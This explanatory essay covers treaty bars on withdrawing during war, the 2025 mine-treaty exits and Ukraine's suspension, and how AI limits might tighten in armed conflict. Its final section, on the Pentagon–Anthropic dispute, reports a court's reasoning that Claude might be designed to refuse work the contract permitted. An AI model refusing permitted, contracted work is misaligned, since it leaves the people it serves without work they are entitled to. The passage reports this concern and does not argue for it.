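The four Geneva Conventions share a clause that prevents a party from leaving during a war, and Additional Protocol I has a similar one. Several weapons treaties also bar withdrawal during a war. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Another is the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, has the same bar as the Ottawa Convention. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty, which forbids its parties to have or use nuclear weapons, also has a bar.

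| Treaty | Notice | When war blocks the exit | What must end first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 (Articles 63, 62, 142 and 158) | One year | The state is in a conflict when it gives notice | The war, by a conclusion of peace, and the release and return of protected people |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 (Article 99) | One year | The state is in a conflict or occupation when the year runs out | The conflict or occupation, and the final release, return or resettlement of protected people |
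| CCW, 1980 (Article 9) | One year | As in Protocol I | As in Protocol I and, for some of the CCW's own protocols, also the work of any UN peacekeeping force in the area |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 (Article 20) | Six months | The state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out | The armed conflict |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 (Article 17) | Twelve months | The state is in an armed conflict when the twelve months run out | The state's part in any armed conflict |

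Under the Geneva Conventions, Protocol I and the CCW, a state that withdraws during a war stays bound until the war is over and the people the treaty protects have been released and repatriated. Without the second condition in the Geneva Conventions, a state could leave on the day the war ended and hold its remaining prisoners without owing them anything under the treaty. The Geneva Conventions also require peace to have been concluded, which can keep a state bound for years after the fighting stops, since governments often conclude peace late or never. The newer clauses require the conflict to have ended instead.

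The Geneva clause applies only if the state was in a conflict when it gave notice. Read literally, it lets a state that gives notice in peacetime leave a year later, even if it has been at war for most of that year. A lawyer could reply that this reading defeats the clause's purpose, but the later drafters removed the problem by making the clause apply if the state is at war when the notice period ends.

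The bars on leaving also differ in the kinds of war they cover. Protocol I's bar covers conflicts between states, occupations and wars against colonial or racist rule. The CCW's original bar has the same scope, and a 2001 amendment extends it to civil wars for the states that accept it. The Ottawa Convention and the nuclear ban treaty refer to "an armed conflict" without specifying the kind. The Philippines, a party to both, has fought communist rebels since 1969 and might be unable to leave either treaty as long as that fighting counts as an armed conflict.

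When a state leaves under any of the five clauses, the treaty continues among the remaining parties, whereas Japan's notice in 1934 ended the Washington Treaty for everyone. The Ottawa Convention's clause is the only one of the five under which any state is known to have given notice, so most of the evidence on how a bar on leaving during a war works in practice comes from that landmine treaty.

### Notice in January, war in May

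Suppose a party to the Ottawa Convention gives notice of withdrawal on 10 January. The six-month notice period ends on 10 July, but a neighbour invades on 15 May and the two are still fighting when the period ends. The withdrawal does not take effect, and the state may not lay, make or store anti-personnel mines for the rest of the war. If the conflict ends the following March, the withdrawal takes effect then, apparently without a fresh notice.

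If the invasion came on 10 August instead, the state would have left the treaty a month earlier. The bar would no longer apply, and the state could lay mines on the first day of the war, even though its notice, its enemy and its need for mines would be the same. A short war in May and June would also leave the July date unchanged, because the state would be at peace again when the period ran out.

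The clause applies no matter who started the war, but the attacker can avoid it more easily. A government planning to invade in August can give notice in January and leave the treaty before the war begins. Its victim doesn't know the date and may give notice too late. An enemy could even attack early to keep the other side bound, though it would need stronger reasons than that to do so.

### Five neighbours of Russia leave

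On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland publicly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland took two more weeks to consider leaving.

The three Baltic states gave formal notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, listed their departure dates as 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026 (United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits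 from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The UN entry makes each withdrawal date "subject to the condition" in Article 20(3) that the state is not in an armed conflict when its six months run out. No court or committee ruled on whether any of the five states was in one. The question was easy to answer because none of them was fighting, and sending weapons to Ukraine had not made them belligerents. When the first date arrived, the mine-clearing charity MAG stated that the Baltic countries were no longer bound. A state with troops in combat abroad could have caused a serious dispute, and the clause does not specify who would settle it.

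A withdrawing state must also fully explain its reasons. An article reposted in Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* describes this as "not a high bar", since nobody has to accept the reasons. Estonia explained in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) that regional security had deteriorated since it joined the treaty in 2004 and that Russia's war threatened Estonia's existence. It wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action", and thought mines could slow an invading force if combined with other weapons. It added that it would continue to observe the Geneva Conventions and take precautions to protect civilians.

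*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, gives another reason why Ukraine's neighbours left the mine ban treaty. Ukraine was still a party when Russia invaded and could not withdraw, so they left while they lawfully could. The Baltic states are building a fortified belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and plan to lay anti-personnel mines there only if hostilities begin.

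Poland and Finland have removed a legal obstacle to anti-personnel mines and now plan to obtain them. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Those figures come from the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, as summarised in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

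### Ukraine suspends the treaty

Ukraine ratified the Ottawa Convention in 2005. Russia never joined, and has used anti-personnel mines extensively since its invasion. On 29 June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the convention. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), this made Ukraine the first state to refuse its duties under the treaty during a conflict. The foreign ministry said the treaty had put Ukraine in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself (Petrenko, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

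Under Article 20(3), an ordinary withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended. Ukraine announced a suspension instead. Parliament approved the suspension with 299 votes, and it is to last until Russia's armed aggression completely stops (Bereziuk, in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). On 18 July Ukraine told the UN that it had suspended the treaty as of the previous day. The notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence that relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article.

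The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) sets out the fuller argument in Ukraine's draft law on the suspension. The Ottawa Convention doesn't mention suspension, so Ukraine argues that the Vienna Convention's general rules apply. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change in the circumstances on which its consent was based. Ukraine says it relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It argues that it could not have foreseen a war with Russia when it joined the Ottawa Convention, and that the invasion therefore removed an essential basis of its consent.

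The clinic's paper, which Human Rights Watch (2025) also published, rejects this view. Article 1 of the Ottawa Convention bans mines "under any circumstances", and Article 20 delays withdrawal during a conflict. The parties meant the treaty to apply in war, so the lack of a clause on suspension cannot mean that a belligerent may suspend it.

Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, examines the Vienna Convention's grounds for suspending a treaty in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). The other parties have not consented to Ukraine's suspension. Russia cannot have breached a treaty it never joined. Doing without mines puts Ukraine at a disadvantage but is not impossible. Kolb also considers the argument that a state with the right to withdraw from a treaty must have the lesser right to suspend it. If so, a suspension must meet the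 same conditions as a withdrawal, and would have no effect until the war ended.

Kolb is less sure about the plea of changed circumstances. The Ottawa Convention is primarily a disarmament treaty, and perhaps Ukraine joined on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight a mine-laying enemy without mines of its own. But he notes that no international tribunal has accepted this plea since the Vienna Convention entered into force. Even a state with a good case must first follow a procedure involving the other parties, so Ukraine could not suspend the treaty at once and on its own.

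The plea seems weak. The negotiators included Article 20(3) because they foresaw that a party at war might want to leave. Ukraine can answer that it did not foresee this war, with a neighbour that had promised not to attack. But Article 62 also requires the change to have radically transformed the duties still to be performed, and Ukraine's duty not to use mines is the same one it accepted in 2005. The war has made that duty much harder to keep, but Article 20(3) was written for that situation.

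### How the other parties responded

Switzerland decided on 15 October 2025 to object formally to Ukraine's announcement that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention (Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention*). Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and use of mines, but held that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect. A handful of other states also objected.

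The treaty's annual meeting in December 2025 also concluded, in a final report that Kolb quotes, that the Convention does not permit suspension. It called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to keep working within the Convention. Ukraine did not attend. The meeting recorded that Ukraine and Greece had missed their deadlines for destroying old stockpiles, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*.

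A commentary in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, calls the suspension by far the most serious threat to the treaty, worse than the five withdrawals. That is fair as a judgment of the legal damage, even if not of the number of mines. The five states followed Article 20's rules for withdrawal. If a party could suspend the treaty in the middle of a war, no belligerent would need to withdraw, and the bar on leaving during a war would have no effect.

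The parties' finding has not changed what Ukraine does. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* cited signs that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines since 2024, on an unclear scale, and that workshops in Ukraine were making them. It described such use and production as violations "if confirmed" and asked the treaty's compliance committee to raise the matter with Ukraine.

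By November, Human Rights Watch had stopped hedging. Its *Landmines* (2026) states that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including drone-delivered types, and remains fully bound by the treaty. The findings come from the Landmine Monitor, to which Human Rights Watch contributes, so they are those of campaigners for the ban. When the treaty's next annual meeting opened in Geneva on 30 November 2026, Ukraine was still formally a party and, by that account, still using mines.

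Without the bar on withdrawing during a war, Ukraine could have given notice in mid-2025 and used mines lawfully from early 2026. The bar has not stopped Ukraine's use of mines, but it has kept that use illegal. The illegality matters if another party to the treaty wants to bring a case, though Delval and Rogers point out that this party would first have to show that the treaty lets a state sue over a breach that did not harm it directly.

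### Leaving because supreme interests are at stake

By contrast, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 lets a party leave during a war, with no extra delay. Its Article X, the best-known supreme-interests clause, allows a state to withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must describe those events in a notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months ahead. An attack on its nuclear sites would be an obvious reason to invoke the clause.

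North Korea is the closest there has been to a test case. It gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the notice a day before the three-month notice period ended, and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day. The other parties have never formally agreed on whether it left. Under the Geneva Conventions, a withdrawal announced during a conflict cannot take effect until peace is concluded. A similar rule might have added another argument against North Korea's withdrawal, because the Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty, but it would hardly have stopped the weapons programme.

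The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a party withdraw, even during a war, on ninety days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 and customary law would still forbid that party to use gas. The Ottawa negotiators copied the convention's phrase "never under any circumstances" for their ban on mines, but not its withdrawal clause.

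The nuclear ban treaty combines the two clauses. A party that wants to leave must decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as under the NPT. It must then wait twelve months, and if it is in an armed conflict when they end, it stays bound until it is no longer in any, even if that conflict was its reason for leaving. A party that feels threatened but is at peace when the twelve months end can leave then.

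That combination would suit a treaty whose drafters expect governments to insist on a right to withdraw in an emergency but don't want anyone to use it during a war. It is untested. The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), and none of them has nuclear weapons. Such a state gives up much less by staying bound during a war than a nuclear power would.

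### Does a bar drive states out early?

A bar on leaving a treaty during a war gives a state a reason to leave at the first sign of danger, or never to join. The five withdrawals seem to support this objection. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2025) warned that governments seriously undermine humanitarian law when they keep such treaties in peacetime but leave them because of war or new security concerns.

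The bar on wartime withdrawal probably wasn't the only reason for leaving early. Even without it, the six-month notice period would have kept mines out of the opening battles, when a small country facing an invasion would most want them. The Ottawa Convention also bans making and storing mines in peacetime, so Finland could not have planned to produce a million of them while it remained a party. A treaty that restricted only wartime use would give a threatened state less reason to leave early, because the state could prepare while still a party. Similarly, a limit on deploying AI would give a state less reason to leave early than a limit on training it.

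It is harder to tell whether the bar on wartime withdrawal keeps states from joining. Kolb raises the possibility but does not settle it. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the Ottawa Convention, but a state that wants to keep its mines would have reason enough to stay out even without Article 20.

Lebanon offers some evidence on the other side. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) recounts that Lebanon had cited its security situation as an obstacle to joining since the early 2000s, then joined on 1 May 2026, during a conflict. The treaty took effect for Lebanon on 1 November. But Lebanon gave up rather little, since it says it has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and it has many to clear from its own land. Its decision shows that a bar on wartime withdrawal need not deter a state at war from joining, but not what a state that relied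 on mines would do.

Defenders of the bar can reply that a state which leaves early does so in public. The ministers' statement of March 2025 came more than nine months before the Baltic states were free of the treaty and eleven months before Poland was. The other parties had time to object, and Russia had time to adjust its plans. Delval and Rogers think the countries partly wanted the publicity, because it showed Russia that they were ready to fight. If the bar had not existed and Poland had waited for an invasion before withdrawing, other states would have had no warning before the war.

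Notice of withdrawal is only useful if others can act on it. Humanitarian groups condemned the withdrawals, and Canada expressed regret while blaming Russia for them, but nobody had the power under the treaty to delay or penalise a departure. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the Washington Treaty, and the other naval powers could not persuade it to stay. Notice is also ambiguous, because a state that fears an attack gives the same notice as a state that is planning one.

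Longer notice would give the other parties more time, but it would also strengthen the objection. Under a two-year rule, Estonia would have remained bound until 27 June 2027. If Russia had attacked before then and was still fighting on that date, Estonia would have had to fight without mines until the war ended.

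## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The seven precedents offer a drafter very different models, from duties that begin when fighting starts to limits that a government can suspend by giving written notice.

| Case | Trigger | Who decides | What changes | Exceptions | Withdrawal | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions | Armed conflict, a declaration of war, or occupation | Each belligerent; a court may rule later | Duties to prisoners, the wounded and civilians begin | Only where a rule itself provides one | One year's notice; no effect during a war | Uneven for prisoners, poor for civilians |
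| Weapons reviews (Article 36) | A state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon | That state | Nothing; the duty is the same in peace and war | None | One year's notice; no effect during a conflict | Fewer than 20 states known to review weapons |
| Cultural property (enhanced protection) | A listing, which a state can request after fighting starts | A committee of twelve states | Attacks need stronger grounds and higher approval; the side holding the site may not use it militarily | Attack as the only feasible way to end military use | One year's notice; no effect during a conflict | Damage at some listed sites; nobody knows whether listing helps |
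| Riot control agents | Use as a method of warfare | The user; the OPCW can identify the chemical | Gas that police may use becomes unlawful | None for military necessity; the United States claims some defensive uses | Ninety days' notice, even during a war | Strong evidence of use in Ukraine |
| Turkish Straits | "Time of war" | Turkey | Belligerents' warships may not pass | Return to base | Two years' notice | Turkey has enforced the rule since 2022 but did not in 2014 |
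| Naval building limits | A war that a party thinks affects its naval defence | That party | The limits may stop | Two duties continued under the 1922 treaty | Two years' notice (1922 treaty) | Parties suspended the 1936 limits within a month of the war's start |
| Bar on leaving the mine ban | A conflict under way when the six months' notice ends | Nobody in particular | Withdrawal has no effect until the conflict ends | None | Six months' notice in peacetime | Five states left in peacetime; Ukraine announced a suspension during its war |

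### Choices for a drafter

Duties that depend on a fact begin as soon as it occurs, but those that depend on a decision can be delayed. Ukraine's first emergency listing of cultural sites, for example, came eighteen months after the full-scale invasion. Such delays matter because violations tend to occur early in a war, according to the summary of Morrow's book *Order within anarchy*.

When a duty depends on a decision, there may also be nothing to violate until that decision is made. A duty that depends on the facts applies even if a government denies it is in an armed conflict, so the government still owes its prisoners humane treatment, and a court can later convict its officers. Lviv's city centre, by contrast, had no enhanced protection until the committee listed it in September 2023, so even a party to the Second Protocol could not have violated that protection in July. But a decision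 also gives everyone a known date and a public list, which makes it harder for an attacker to claim ignorance.

Only the Montreux Convention relies mainly on a state outside the war, and its rule has held well since 2022. But Turkey alone controls passage through the straits. If a belligerent could get the same help from ten neutral countries, each could argue that refusing would make no difference.

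Whether armies follow a rule does not seem to depend on whether it has an exception for military necessity. Among eight areas of the law of war, Morrow ranks compliance higher for cultural property than for prisoners, although the 1954 Convention allows a plea of necessity and the ban on torturing prisoners does not. He attributes this ranking mainly to how many people are in a position to break each rule.

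Even absolute rules usually contain exceptions, which the drafters put in the definitions. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a historical survey from the American think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the ban on cluster munitions as an example. The treaty forbids their use "under any circumstances", but its definition leaves out certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms and aim at a single target. Australia made sure that the definition excluded one of its artillery shells. An exception of this kind is still better than a necessity clause, because governments settle it in peacetime and a commander cannot widen it during a battle.

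### Conduct tightens, capability does not

Duties that begin or become stricter because of war almost always govern conduct, such as how an army treats prisoners, what it attacks or where it sends its ships. None of the treaties lowers a production limit when fighting starts. In war, the naval powers could suspend their limits on capability, meaning what a state may build or possess, while the bans on making chemical weapons and landmines stay the same.

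Article XVII of the Washington Treaty comes closest to an exception. It barred a party at war from taking over foreign ships in its yards, but left that party free to build its own. The rule against leaving the mine ban treaty during armed conflict prolongs the treaty's ban on production but doesn't make it stricter.

The pattern shows what governments have been willing to sign, but it doesn't show what would work. A production limit that tightened in war might fail, but none of the seven cases includes one that failed.

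### Scharre and Lamberth's survey

To learn which limits on military AI might hold, Scharre and Lamberth examined earlier attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. They call an agreement successful if it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use.

In their view, a limit's success depends on whether governments want it and whether it is workable. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems, and military value counts most. A limit is more workable if it draws a clear line, if armed forces can obey it in practice, if other states can see whether they do, and if only a few states need to agree. Earlier bans on similar weapons also help.

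Parts of the survey support the pattern. The naval treaties limited warship building for 14 years of peace and ended as war approached. The American and Soviet nuclear treaties also limited what the two sides produced and deployed in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complicated rules may be more viable in peacetime.

However, the kind of rule that governments most readily accept for wartime seems to be the kind they most often break. The survey's summary table has three entries for treaties that regulated how states could use a weapon without banning it. The submarine rules failed, the 1980 rules on landmines were unsuccessful, and the rules on incendiary weapons had mixed success. Four other entries are for treaties that banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth rate all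 four "generally successful, with some exceptions".

The comparison rests on only seven entries and is biased towards the bans. States agree to give up a weapon completely when they don't value it much, which would make a ban on it easier to keep, whatever form the ban took. The rating for landmines dates from 2022, before five states left the treaty and Ukraine announced that it was suspending it. The survey covers only weapons, so it does not assess the rules on prisoners, museums or the Turkish Straits, which make up much of the evidence that duties tighten in war.

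In the survey's own cases, whether a rule is complete seems to matter more than whether it covers use or possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas, but it largely held on the battlefields of the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can coordinate on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

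Scharre and Lamberth also argue that restraint with gas, submarines and bombers might have been easier if armed forces had entered war without them. Their account of gas in the Second World War weakens this argument. The British, Americans, Germans and Soviets each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and those stocks deterred the other side from using its own.

They conclude that a treaty's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. Morrow's statistics are better evidence on this point, at least for wars between states. He found that each side's response to the other's violations was 28 to 162 per cent stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty than when only one or neither had.

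### Cost to the belligerent

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that a limit on conduct usually hurts a belligerent less than a limit on capability. A country can feed its prisoners and still win, but it may lose if it stops building ships while its enemy continues. Gas also fits this explanation, because British planners thought explosive bombs would work better than gas against German troops landing on the beaches.

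But states may break a limit even when keeping it would give up little military advantage. Scharre and Lamberth consider the bombing of cities in the Second World War largely ineffective, and both Britain and Germany tried at first to avoid it. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Germany launched the Blitz, and neither side managed to go back to the earlier limits.

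### Whether others can see a breach

Visibility does not explain which duties tighten in war. A battleship takes years to build in a yard that spies can watch, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that this may be why the Washington Treaty had no inspections. Yet the naval powers let each other suspend the limits on battleships in war, while they kept rules on submarine attacks, which often had no neutral witness.

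Visibility helps explain why inspected limits are vulnerable in war. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. War makes that balance harder to strike, because an enemy can use the same information to choose targets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty. But a government can stop cooperating. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Russia did this a year after invading Ukraine, though it was not at war with the United States.

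Breaches of rules on conduct are easier to detect than breaches of production limits because the enemy is usually the victim. Soldiers who are gassed know it, even if they cannot prove who did it, whereas a factory that exceeds its quota harms nobody until the weapons reach the front. Confidential weapons reviews are even harder to check, which may be one reason so few states seem to conduct them.

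### Fear of retaliation

Retaliation best explains why some limits on conduct hold once fighting has begun. Morrow rated compliance on a four-level scale and compared what each side did to the other. In 580 of 1,066 entries both sides were on the same level, and in only 76 were they more than one level apart. Retaliation may not account for all of this similarity, since both sides can also behave well of their own accord. But he found just seven cases in which a side kept treating enemy wounded humanely despite frequent major violations by the other.

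If one belligerent breaks a rule on conduct, the other can retaliate in kind, often within days. It can't respond to extra shipbuilding the same way, because it is probably already building ships as fast as it can. A wartime limit on capability would therefore lack the threat of retaliation in kind, which does the most to enforce limits on conduct.

The Geneva Conventions ban reprisals, so as written they fit this explanation badly. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that states and soldiers still expect restraint in return. Morrow's figures support that view, but they also suggest that people outside an army's protection gain least from reciprocity. Compliance is worst on the treatment of civilians, who usually cannot retaliate.

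Fear of retaliation also works badly when an enemy can mistake an accident for a decision, as the bombing of London showed. It does not explain the closure of the Turkish Straits, where an outside state enforces the rule.

### Cases that fit badly

The submarine rules are the hardest to explain by the burden of compliance. The First World War had already shown that submarines could hardly obey them, yet the negotiators allowed no suspension in war. But the rules burdened some states more than others. At the Washington conference, Britain had proposed banning submarines altogether, but France and others refused. A strict rule on their use gave Britain part of what it wanted and would hamper any enemy that relied on them.

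It is therefore surprising that Morrow ranks conduct on the high seas third among his eight areas, behind only chemical and biological weapons and ceasefires. This may be partly because some states had little opportunity to commit violations. Some of the states that scored well while their enemies committed frequent violations had not sent their navies where they could attack merchant ships.

The mine ban is awkward for a different reason. It places a heavy burden on a country resisting invasion, and Ukraine did not have to fear retaliation in kind, because Russia was already using mines. Both facts help explain why Ukraine broke the rule, but not why so many governments had agreed to be bound during a war. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many of them may have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. Governments estimate the burden of a wartime duty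 when they sign the treaty, and the estimate can be badly wrong by the time they have to carry it out.

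## AI deployment limits that tighten in armed conflict

A rule on how armies use AI in war would limit conduct, which is the kind of limit governments have been most willing to tighten when fighting starts. It could also build on existing law, which requires armies to follow the same rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution to protect civilians whether or not they use software to pick targets. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, report that governments accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Governments also agree that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

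Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that existing law implicitly requires human control, while the United States regards human control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply with the law. The difference could matter a great deal in a long war, because if human control is only guidance, a commander who drops it to save time has not necessarily broken any law.

### What the AI laws exclude

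The laws written specifically for AI do not settle the question, because the two best known exclude military use. One of them, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, states in Article 3(4), "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The negotiators had little choice, since the Council's 1949 statute excludes defence from its work in almost the same words. Article 3 also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided the activities comply with international law.

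The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, has a narrower exclusion. Under Article 2(3), it does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under the Act's recitals, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes, as a general-purpose model might be, is still covered, but an army's military use of it is not. A European army could therefore buy a model that meets every EU requirement for the civilian market and use it to propose targets, with no further duties under the Act.

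Both exclusions apply in peace as well as war. But when an army takes over civilian software at the start of fighting, their effect is much like that of Article 89 of the Chicago Convention. If a transport ministry lends its traffic-camera software to the army for military use only, the Act stops applying to that use just as mistakes become more dangerous.

### The autonomous weapons text

Governments have come closest to a wartime rule on AI in their talks on autonomous weapons. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the weapon's user may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Some of these weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot makes every decision by remote control.

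A group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the report for the CCW's parties a few days later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that humanitarian law applies and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. It also lists ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life and covers accountability.

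The experts defined these weapons by what they can do. Before the report's adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that the description "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed" (United Nations). The rule on tear gas, by contrast, depends on purpose. A capability-based definition suits weapons because a manufacturer cannot escape the rules by calling an attack drone defensive. It would suit language models badly, since almost any capable model can suggest targets if asked, and the rule would therefore cover even a copy used to schedule truck repairs.

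Several ideas disappeared in the last round of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, had also asked states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, though they could have kept a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. Removing the references to design and development fits the pattern in the older treaties.

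Even the remaining text may add less than it appears to, because Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" only restates duties a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that the passage on legal reviews obliges it to do what Article 36 requires. It also insisted that the report does not require states to share source code or training data.

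### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, gave experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and recalled that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations.

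That majority could not decide the matter, because the CCW's 128 parties act by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings that week. Russia had told the other parties in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

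If a binding CCW protocol does emerge, it would benefit from the convention's existing factual trigger, which is borrowed from the Geneva Conventions. The CCW's bar on withdrawing during wartime would also cover the new protocol.

The harm from the delay is hard to measure. States banned blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them widely, which is an encouraging precedent. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people, so there may still be time for a similar ban. But outsiders often cannot tell how much a person contributed to a particular strike, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. The ICRC already describes the broader class of autonomous weapons, including those aimed at objects, as spreading fast.

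### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Some of the limits on how armies use commercial AI come from the companies that sell it. A dispute in the United States has tested how well these limits hold when a military customer wants them removed. The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, its family of general-purpose language models. Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement.

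On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* dates the formal decision to 3 March, four days after the public announcement. The pressure on these limits therefore began before the new war in the Middle East, which started on 28 February.

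Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California held that the department had acted unlawfully under a statute about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel decision under a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and the contract permitted. The court had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

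In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

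Anthropic kept its two limits, but they no longer restrain the department that objected to them, which can buy from someone else. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that other developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the ruling stands. The government can argue that an army cannot plan an operation around software that may refuse part of the work, and that elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. That argument supports putting the limits in law. If a state had joined a treaty that barred a function in wartime, a contract for "all lawful uses" would automatically exclude that function.

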